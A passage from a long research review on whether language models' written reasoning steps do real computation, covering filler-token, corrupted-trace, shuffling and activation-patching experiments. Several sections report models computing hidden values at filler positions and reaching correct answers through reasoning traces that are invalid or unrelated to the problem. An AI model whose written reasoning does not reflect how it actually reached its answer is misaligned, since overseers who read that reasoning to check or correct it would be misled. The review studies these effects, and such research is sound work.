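| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that started with both strategies learned within about 40 steps to use the right one for each type of problem. The other two models never developed the strategy they lacked. This is close to the thought-action model's prediction that learning selects among existing sub-policies.

But selection does not explain every gain. The backward-only model had no choice of method, yet its accuracy on problems suited to working backwards rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. Reinforcement learning had made it more reliable at long calculations. Its accuracy rose only when the training problems were longer than those in the fine-tuning examples, and fell when they were short.

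In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same division in models trained by others. They first used a reasoning model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its chains into between 5 and 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its residual stream. They then built a hybrid in which the base model generated the text while the reasoning model processed the same text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model determined which vector to add.

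For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrid closed an average of 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, using vectors at only about 5% to 12% of tokens. With the largest pair, accuracy on GSM8K was 69.5% for the base model, 95.5% for the hybrid and 97.2% for the reasoning model. When the vectors were chosen at random, the hybrid closed between 20% and 28% of the gap. When they were replaced with random directions, it did worse than the base model.

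A choice among 15 vectors carries far too little information to pass on a five-digit partial sum. So when the hybrid solved a problem, the base model must have done most of the arithmetic, while the reasoning model contributed the timing. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning selects skills, and it implies that the text written between these choices does real computation.

The paper's title overstates the results for the larger models on harder problems. On competition-style mathematics, the hybrids with 7 and 32 billion parameters recovered only about 50% to 60% of the difference. The researchers also trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens, so a vector may contain some of what the reasoning model learned.

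The method recovered much less, about 8% on average, for four distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's chains. Venhoff and colleagues give an average of 11%, which seems to include a fifth model with both kinds of training. They infer that imitation teaches new ways of reasoning, but acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture what these models do. DeepSeek's results also support this inference. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 47% of the 2024 AIME problems after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 73% when trained instead to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

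### One word, and 250 others

The newest evidence comes from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026), which works directly with the written tokens. It compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model almost always began with the word "Alright", whereas the base model began in many different ways.

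The researchers forced the base model to begin with "Alright" and let it write the rest. Its accuracy rose to 13.2%, closing about a third of the gap to the trained model. The word is unrelated to any particular problem, so it is very unlikely to have supplied a value. It is the closest equivalent in a real language model to the symbol A on the grid. The effect is modest, though, since the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and forcing "Alright, I" raised it only to 11.6%.

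Zhang and colleagues then let the trained model intervene throughout. At every step, the software compared the two models' preferred next tokens. It used the trained model's token where they differed and let the base model write everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the full gain.

The paper's subtitle describes these interventions as "a few decisions", but the responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens per response. That is enough to change much more than the choice of method. In 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, three quarters of the changes were to ordinary words and only 2.2% were to numbers. That is still about five numbers per response, and correcting one number can save a solution. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of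 those numbers from that of the other changes.

A general signal to reflect did not reproduce the gain. The trained model wrote "Wait" almost six times per response, and the base model 0.3 times. When a fixed rule inserted "Wait" into the base model's text, after formulas where a new heading began, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening lowered accuracy to 0.3%. If such words work as thought actions, they work only in the right places, and part of the trained model's skill is recognising those places.

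### Whether training adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. That question is separate from what chain-of-thought tokens do. If a model could already add numbers step by step, and training only made it do so more often, each partial sum it wrote would still be a newly computed value.

Much of the dispute is about results on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. According to Zhang and colleagues, Yang Yue and others found in 2025 that base models catch up with their trained versions when k is large. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the trained model did much better than the base model on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts both solved about 61% of the problems. Training seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already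 solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

However, pass@k can overstate a model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses widely will sometimes be right by luck in 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues' base model gave an average of 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts at a problem.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training might not reach new problems. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem and gives each the score

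(r − r̄) / σ

where r is the attempt's reward, r̄ the average reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. (In practice, a small constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) If every attempt fails, r and r̄ are both zero, so every score is zero and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would fail all 16 about 98% of the time. This is the practical form of the theory's requirement that p_c be above zero.

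Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points across five models. Cai and colleagues then added three rounds of help from a stronger model. In each round, they chose about 20 problems at the edge of what the model being trained could solve, fine-tuned it on the stronger model's solutions, and continued with reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. Of 538 problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, though the models lost the ability to solve 38 others. The new abilities may have come from the stronger model's solutions, with reinforcement learning making them reliable.

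The best evidence that reinforcement learning itself can add something comes from problems that combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training, using expressions with structures they had not seen before. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of linked problems, where solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69%, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original single problems.

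Training on the separate skills is less effective. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning often solved more than 69% of problems on each of two mathematical skills, but this rarely carried over to problems that needed both. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

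Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that when their fine-tuning examples included problems with two linked parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. They note that this conflicts with a 2025 study by Lifan Yuan and others, in which models learned through reinforcement learning to combine skills they already had. The models in the two studies may have differed in how many examples of combined skills they had seen beforehand, but this would be hard to establish for any model trained on large amounts of web text.

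Linked problems are also the weakest case for the idea that thoughts act as cues. The answer to the first part is an input to the second, and it differs from problem to problem, so no fixed word like "Alright" could replace it. The model has to compute that answer and keep it available. If the model writes the answer down, the token is still a thought action by the formal definition, but it helps because it holds the answer.

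Some tokens in a trained chain may help in neither way. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that the reasoning affects the answer, or that another model could tell from the reasoning alone which answer it supports. One likely cause is that training usually gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit.

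## Whether the content matters: filler tokens and corrupted traces

One way to test whether a chain's content matters is to replace it with text that has none, such as a row of dots. If a model does as well with the dots as with written reasoning, the words are unlikely to be what helped. Researchers have also kept the words but broken their connection to the problem, by training models on reasoning from other problems or by shuffling the words of a finished chain.

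Filler tokens such as dots could help a model in several ways:

- They add positions to compute in, which gives the network more parallel width but no more serial depth.
- They add places to hold hidden values, in the vectors at the dots.
- They act as cues. Extra text changes the context, and in a different context the model may be more likely to recall a fact it already knows or use a method it already has.

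If a model uses the dots to compute or store something about the question, they have to come after the question, because a token can't attend to later tokens. Copying the vectors at the dots from one run into another should also transfer the hidden value. A cue could work without any information from the question, but its effect should depend on which tokens it contains.

### Learning to use dots

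Early tests found that putting unrelated text before the answer didn't help models. Sachan (2023) reported this for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, and Tamera Lanham had already found the same with Claude.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) then showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can use filler if it gets the right training. They trained a small four-layer network with 34 million parameters on a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the question is whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because 75, 22 and 13 give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. There are many combinations to check, but the network can check them in parallel because no check depends on another.

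With 12 strings of three digits, a network that answered immediately got 66% right, which is close to chance on this task. With dots before the answer, accuracy was 100%, even though the network without dots had gone through its training data five times as often. Pfau and colleagues suggest that the network could add one pair of strings at each dot, then search in the next layer for a third string that completes the sum. To check whether the dots held useful results, they froze a trained network and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them.

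The network learned this method only when half of its training examples contained a written chain that listed the sum of every pair. When it trained on dots alone, it did no better than a network without them. It also failed to learn the method in eight of nine runs when later steps in the written chains depended on earlier results. Human working mostly has this step-by-step dependence, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. They also expected that filler would not help large models much with adding whole numbers, because the task is too simple.

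A transformer that answers after a row of filler dots is still limited to problems in TC0, even if the number of dots grows polynomially with the input's length. So if theorists are right that the five-object shuffle lies outside TC0, those dots can't replace a written chain of thought on that problem at every input length.

### Gains without special training

The expectation about large models was wrong. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) told models to answer mathematics problems immediately and placed filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on 907 fairly easy competition problems, and counting to 100 raised it from 47% to 59% on generated arithmetic. As far as is known, nobody had trained the model specifically to use filler.

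The kind of filler made little difference to Opus 4.5. It scored 50% on the competition problems with dots, 51% with 300 words of mock Latin, and 51% with the problem repeated five times. Repeats aren't free of content, though, because they let the model process the beginning of the problem with the end already in context.

A reader of the post suggested that the prompt might be raising accuracy by signalling that a correct answer was important. Greenblatt tested this and found that the filler tokens themselves made the difference. Accuracy stayed at about 46% when he announced the filler without supplying it, and was 51% again when he supplied it but called it a distraction.

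Filler does not help every model. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gained nothing from it on either set of problems. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46% to 53% on the competition problems but fell from 53% to 32% on the arithmetic problems.

Filler also helps much less than written reasoning. With 12,000 tokens to reason in, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same competition problems, 45 percentage points more than when it answered at once. Filler added about six points, and more filler didn't help. With a count to 3,000 as filler, the model solved 50%. On these problems, most of the benefit of a chain of thought evidently comes from what the model writes about the problem, not from the space the tokens take up.

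### Hidden values at the dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, at the filler positions. The models answered four types of question, with dots, counting or the alphabet between the question and the answer. The example questions in the prompt also contained filler.

| Type of question | Model | Without filler | With filler |
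|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number (Mozart's age at death plus 93) | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two facts (the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon) | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| A letter (the last letter of the capital of Haryana) | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| A system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

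Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the models use filler to work on the question. When Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, wrote its own filler, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting numbers.

In a shortened version of one system of equations, ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and the model has to find 3da − 79. It must compute 102, 81, 243 and 164 in that order, because each step needs the one before. Adding dots doubled accuracy on these questions, even though dots add no serial depth. The whole calculation must therefore fit into the depth of a single pass at least sometimes, and the dots helped the models use that depth better. So when extra tokens help on a serial task, they may not be supplying serial steps.

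Attention patterns provide the first evidence about the mechanism. In DeepSeek V3, the answer position attended most to the question in the 40th layer. There, the question received 15.8% of the answer position's attention without filler and 3% or 4% with it. The filler received 13% (for ten dots) or 18% (for a hundred). The filler positions attended to the question and to earlier filler. With filler, information seemed to travel from the question to the answer mostly through the dots rather than directly.

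To see what the dots contained, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens. This method takes a vector from the middle of the network and converts it into next-token scores, as the model normally does with the last layer's vector. The highest-scoring token roughly indicates what the vector represents. For a question like tungsten plus carbon, the first fact (74) tended to appear at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. The sum (80) appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got a question wrong, both facts were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

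Values can be readable even if the model doesn't use them, so the researchers also tested whether it does. In 500 pairs of fact-plus-number questions with the same number but different facts, they copied the cached keys and values at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, but the model gave that answer only 13% of the time. In the equations, the corresponding answer rose from about 236th to 15th place, and the model gave it in 6.4% of cases. Its answer changed in 35% of cases, usually to one that was correct for neither question.

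These modest rates would be expected if the dots are only one source of information, since the model still has its own question in the context and can work from that, much as Zhu and colleagues' model used the question again when they edited a digit. The rise in rank is good evidence that the dots hold values the answer depends on, and the location of the effect also supports this. With two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first fact was readable had 93% of the effect of copying all the filler, while copying the other 41 positions did little.

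Brauer and colleagues then compared this hidden computation with a written chain. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through the equations at the answer position, with early values readable in lower layers and later values in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but across many positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. The computation over the dots looked like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions rather than a silent version of the written chain. The comparison is visual and covers one task, and the researchers do not claim that the two methods are different algorithms. If the result holds more generally, a model that can solve a task with dots may still use its written steps when it has them, because it uses the two in different ways.

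### When filler works as a cue

Other results are harder to explain as computation at the filler tokens. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi, Fibonacci numbers and animal names. Across 13 large models and three tasks, the gains reached 13 percentage points, but which kinds helped depended on the model, the task and the number of example questions in the prompt. For Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication, the kinds of filler that hurt most without examples helped most with five or ten. It would be odd for the choice of filler to matter this much if the model only needed more positions for computation.

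In one experiment, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them. The gain on multiplication without example questions remained. The filler positions had no access to the numbers in the question, so they can't have computed or stored anything about them. The researchers suggest that the extra tokens may instead have changed how attention was distributed or shifted the positions of later tokens.

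Filler can also change what kind of text a model writes. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplications right without filler, but close to zero when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours. With these lists, it often wrote long outputs instead of short answers. Such failures don't measure the model's ability to multiply, and some of the gains from filler could come from the opposite change, from long outputs to short answers.

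All three roles have some support, but from different experiments. The transplants show that filler positions held values in DeepSeek V3, while the blocked-attention test shows that Qwen3-235B could benefit from filler that held no information about the question. We can't tell from a rise in accuracy alone which role the filler played.

### Reasoning from the wrong maze

Filler-token experiments remove the content of the reasoning when the model answers, while other experiments corrupt it during training. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of corruption in *Beyond Semantics*, using mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They reduced the architecture of a small Qwen model to about 380 million parameters and trained it from scratch to find a path from a start to a goal.

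The written reasoning came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance left, then adds that cell's neighbours to a list of cells to explore. The trace records when A* adds each cell to the list and when it finishes with that cell. Because A* has exact rules, a program can check every line of a trace that a model writes.

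One network trained on 500,000 mazes, each with its own trace and a correct path. For another network, the researchers kept the mazes and paths but swapped the traces among them, so that each maze came with a search of some other maze. A third network saw only the paths. The table shows how often each found a valid path in new mazes:

| How the test mazes were made | Paths only | Matching traces | Swapped traces |
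|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's algorithm, as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Kruskal's algorithm | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Depth-first search | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| A random walk that digs out caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Swapped traces worked about as well as matching ones, and both worked far better than no traces. When the researchers trained on mazes with random walls instead, swapped traces worked better than matching ones. On new mazes of that kind, the network trained on matching traces solved 56.2%, while the network trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%, even though it never wrote a valid trace before a correct path.

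Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths didn't repair the traces either. It raised accuracy to 99.5% in the swapped Wilson network, whose traces remained invalid, and to 89.6% in the matching one. In the network trained on random walls with matching traces, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results show that relevant content is not necessary for this task, since a network can learn to find paths while writing about the wrong maze. The network with matching traces may still have used their content. To find out what it relied on, a researcher would have to edit the traces it writes.

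One result hints that networks do use matching traces. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell at first and recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. If networks always ignored the content, a mixture should have done no harm. A network probably learns to rely on traces that are always right and to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but can do neither when the two are mixed. This is compatible with Valmeekam and colleagues' conclusion that consistency matters more than correctness.

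They also point out that correct paths often followed invalid traces, even in the network trained on matching traces. On mazes like those in training, 97.7% of its correct paths had a valid trace, but in a separate test with longer searches, the share fell to 51.8% for the hardest mazes. However, a single illegal line makes the whole trace invalid, and in the hardest mazes a correct trace ran to more than 4,000 tokens. A trace with one such error could still have guided the network to the goal.

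It is unclear how the swapped network found its paths. The irrelevant trace may have served as filler, giving the network thousands of positions in which to work on the real maze. The network could also do some of its computing step by step as it writes the answer, because the path is a sequence of moves.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between answers and traces in school mathematics. The models were trained only on valid traces, but their correct answers came with invalid traces more often as problems became harder than those in training. More than half of these invalid traces passed every check of format and arithmetic, and failed only because their steps did not match how the quantities in the problem depended on each other. The paper cautions against concluding that chain of thought doesn't matter, because an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful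 reasoning inside the model.

### Training on wrong solutions

Models pretrained on ordinary text can also learn from faulty reasoning. When Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the mazes, they got largely the same results as with their small networks. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written chains ending in wrong answers can make better training material than correct chains written by people, partly because they are closer to how the model already writes. These chains are less corrupted than swapped traces, since most of the steps in a chain with a wrong answer may be correct.

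In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) found that content mattered at first. They planted errors in the solutions to GSM8K problems, carried each error through to the end, and fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on the result. Accuracy fell from 43.6% with correct solutions to 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. Some of that drop is unsurprising, because a third of the corrupted sets had both wrong reasoning and a wrong final answer, and another third had only a wrong final answer.

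Reinforcement learning then brought the model to about 60%, no matter how corrupt its earlier training had been. A model first trained on just eight three-line examples with absurd sums, like 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.7% for a model first trained on correct GSM8K solutions and 35.0% for one given no examples. The advantage over correct material may be partly luck, since eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%.

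Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of a solution from the examples and learns to solve problems through reinforcement learning. As in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with Llama, the training examples contained errors, but the chains the model wrote afterwards may not have. This model could have learned from the reward to write correct steps and use them, whereas the maze networks kept writing irrelevant ones.

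### Shuffled words

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, left training alone and scrambled finished chains. One model wrote a chain for each question. The researchers changed the order of its words or sentences, put the result in a second model's context, and asked that model for the answer. For one pair of models, accuracy was as follows on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on hard competition mathematics:

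| What the second model received | Exam questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| The chain with all its words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| The chain in shuffled blocks of three words | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| The chain with its sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| The original chain | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Jumbled words gave more than half the full chain's benefit on the exam questions and about 40% of it on the mathematics. Sentence order hardly mattered on either.

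The content still mattered. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no gain, so the second model needed words written for the particular question. It also wasn't just picking out the answer on the exam questions, where removing every sentence that stated the answer made little or no difference. In the mathematics, though, a shuffled chain still contains its numbers, and the answer is probably among them.

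The findings also fit the idea that a chain stores intermediate results. A line such as "8 × 35 = 280" is equally useful anywhere in the chain, provided the model can attend to it. Shuffling whole sentences leaves such lines intact, while shuffling single words separates the 280 from the numbers it came from. This would explain why three-word blocks recovered so much of the loss, and why several of the mathematics tests needed five-word blocks to recover half of it. Wang and Wei prefer the explanation that short combinations of words activate relevant knowledge in the model, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

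It also doesn't show that a model could write its steps in any order. The second model received a chain with all the results already worked out, while the first had to produce each result before using it.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who worked on the maze experiments, thinks results like these call for a different account of what models do. His working hypothesis, he told Quanta Magazine, is that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the tokens before the answer fill the context with material that makes a good answer easier to retrieve. He compared this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words barely matter as long as they bring something useful to mind. He also doubts that a model would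 describe its reasoning step by step before giving a solution, because its training makes that much harder than guessing the solution.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*, put a related idea more formally. They suggest, as a speculation, that a chain is an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. An addition PA is useful for a task T if

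P(the model solves T given T + PA) > P(the model solves T given T alone)

and it doesn't need to mean anything to a person. This is almost the same as Hanna and Corrado's condition for learning to take a thought action, and it has the same gap. A dot, the word "Alright" and a correct partial sum can all satisfy the inequality, so it leaves open whether the tokens cue a memory or supply a new value.

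Retrieval is a natural explanation for some of the evidence. When filler helps a model recall Mozart's age at death, the fact is already in its weights. The word "Alright" in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is a similar case.

Retrieval from training data is a poor explanation for calculations with arbitrary numbers. The training data is unlikely to contain 20018 + 6850, or a system of equations with random constants and nonsense variable names. A model could retrieve the procedure for adding, but it would still have to apply the procedure to these numbers to get a new result. Kambhampati responds that a model doesn't need to have learned a general procedure. It could have absorbed so many examples of what the steps look like that it can assemble a plausible solution, which somebody then verifies. That may describe some chains well, but it is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' edited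 multiplications, most of which gave the result the procedure required.

A common objection to the corrupted-trace experiments is that they used small or specially trained models. The main maze networks had been trained only on mazes, and training on irrelevant traces would have encouraged them to ignore the traces they wrote. Large models learn from text in which the steps of a solution usually are relevant to its answer. The experiment with a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B partly answers this objection, but nobody outside the leading companies can repeat it on those companies' strongest models. The objection applies less to the filler results, which come from large general-purpose models with no special training. Those effects are much smaller, however, such as the six points that Opus 4.5 gained on competition problems.

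Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI has dismissed some of the critical research as "wrong", referring to Apple's studies of reasoning models. The best known of these, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar and colleagues, 2025), reported that models' accuracy on puzzles collapsed beyond a certain level of complexity, and that near this point their chains got shorter although they had tokens to spare. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

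Bubeck may well be right about the puzzles, but that would not settle whether the content of the chain matters. A model could solve every puzzle without using the words in its chain, or fail at hard ones while depending on every line. Bubeck also holds that OpenAI's model reasons as a person would, and pointed to the summary of its chain of thought that the company released with its 2026 proof on the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry. Two human experts had rewritten that summary with the help of another model. It can show that the argument makes sense to a mathematician, but not which of the original tokens the model needed to find it.

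## Whether the answer depends on the written steps: intervention experiments

To find out which tokens a model needs, a researcher can interfere with its chain and see whether the answer changes, or look inside the network to see when the answer is settled. Researchers mainly use four tests. The table applies them to the sum 4821 + 1377 + 9052 + 2618 + 3340, for which a model has written the partial sums 6198, 15250 and 17868 and then the answer, 21208:

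| Test | What the researcher does | Result that suggests dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the chain short | Stops the text after 15250 and asks for the answer at once | The model no longer gives 21208 |
| Editing a step and continuing | Changes 15250 to 15350, deletes the rest and lets the model go on writing | The model gives 21308 |
| Patching a step's activations | Leaves the text alone, but replaces the vectors at 15250 with vectors from a run in which the model wrote 15350 | The model gives 21308 |
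| Reading the settled answer early | Trains a probe to predict the final answer from the network's vectors up to 15250 | The probe can't yet predict 21208 |

Cutting the chain short tests whether the text after the cut still affects the answer. Editing and patching test the content of a particular step, so only they can show that the answer depends on that step. A probe can show when the network contains information about the answer, but not whether the model uses that information. A chain can pass all four tests and still omit something else that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the prompt.

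### Cutting chains short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the tests that cut and edit the chain of thought. They were looking for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its answer is already certain. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut each chain after each sentence in turn, and asked the model to answer from what was left. The chains averaged four sentences.

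The chain changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, compared with more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

In the editing test, a second model wrote a mistaken version of one sentence, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures to get the correct answer, 7.2%, which was one of the options. When the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The model clearly used the altered figure in this case, but the overall scores don't separate such cases from others, because Lanham and colleagues counted any change of answer, whether or not it followed from the mistake.

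A chain can also determine the answer without improving accuracy much. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing a chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the chain more than they did on any other question set except the algebra problems.

In another experiment, a model that couldn't see the question reworded the chains. Accuracy hardly changed, so the original wording probably didn't contain a hidden code that the answering model needed.

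The researchers then compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure, how often a model gave a different answer with a chain than without one. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, larger models also changed their answers less often, and models of every size changed them more often when the sums were harder. The models seemed to depend most on a chain when they could not do the task without one.

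### Errors that reach the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran the editing test on a much larger scale with Google's Gemma-2-9B. They started from 7,691 questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain, deleted the rest, and let the model continue. In the maths problems, the edits changed a number or an operation. In the others, they changed the argument, for example by ruling out the correct option or by confidently asserting a wrong one. The 21,238 continuations came out as follows:

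| Question set | Accuracy before editing | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Carried it into the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Errors reached the answer most often in the sets that the model found hardest. But the school maths problems were also the only ones with altered numbers, so the difference could have come from the kind of edit. To check this, Jia and Mu inserted false statements into the school maths problems, and 6.5% of the errors reached the answer, only slightly more than with altered numbers. When they altered numbers in multistep arithmetic, one of the hard reasoning tasks, 64.5% of the errors reached it.

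A statistical analysis of all 28,584 continuations attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. The second figure probably understates the effect of the kind of edit. In multistep arithmetic, false statements reached the answer only 18.6% of the time, so the kind of edit made a difference of 46 percentage points. Multistep arithmetic had its own difficulty level, the highest, so the analysis could have attributed much of that difference to difficulty.

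The general knowledge questions provide cleaner evidence because all 29 subjects use the same four-option format and the same kinds of edits. The share of errors that reached the answer ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a subject called global facts, and it tended to be higher in subjects where the model was less accurate.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order across the three sets, with rates of 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%. It was less accurate than Gemma on all of them, which fits the idea that the rate depends on how difficult the problems are for the particular model. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 carried over far fewer errors, at most 16.8%, perhaps because it had learned to check its work.

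Jia and Mu used another language model, Claude Haiku, to label whether a continuation had ignored an error or corrected it. When they tried four versions of the instructions, the share of recoveries labelled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, so the split between those two columns of the table is unreliable.

It is easier to establish whether an error reached the answer, and two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed on this every time. Their labels suggest that the published figure for hard reasoning is too high. In a random sample, they found that 24% of the errors in that set had reached the answer. The original labels gave 44%, because the scoring program had misread some answers that were words or option letters. The two people put the rate at 15% for general knowledge and 0% for school maths, so it still rises from school maths to general knowledge to hard reasoning, but less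 steeply than in the published figures.

Jia and Mu describe the chain as "decorative" on easy tasks but say that the answer depends on it on hard ones. Zhu and colleagues' results on long multiplication also fit this pattern. Their model could not do the task at all without a chain, and about three quarters of the edits changed the result as expected.

### Patching a step's activations

An edited number often contradicts the rest of the text, and the model may respond to the contradiction. Patching avoids this by leaving the text unchanged. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tried both methods on the same chains in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*

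Their prompts contained made-up facts about invented names. To answer a question, the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts, each leading from one name to the next, and write down every name. For each step, the researchers prepared a second prompt with one fact changed, so that the step led to a different name. The prompt also contained the facts needed to continue from that name to a different final answer. They then copied the vectors for the new name into the original run, at the position where the model had written the old name, and let the model finish. They counted the answer as depending on a step only if the model gave the exact answer implied by the new name.

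For Qwen3-4B, patching at the eighth layer produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for patching a random position. Editing the name in the text did so in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits exaggerate how much a model depends on its written steps. The gap between text edits and patching was widest, at 20 percentage points, on the easiest questions, which had two facts. It fell to 7 points on questions with six.

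The gap may partly reflect a weakness of patching. A patch at the eighth layer leaves the old name in the text and in the layers below, so the model receives conflicting information. The researchers also patched the changed fact itself in the prompt and had the model write its whole chain again, but it still gave the predicted answer only 83% of the time. Both methods showed that Qwen3-4B used most of the names it had written.

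Patching had no effect from about layer 20 of 36 onwards, presumably because later tokens get the name from the lower layers. Averaging the effect over all layers would therefore make the dependence look much weaker than it is.

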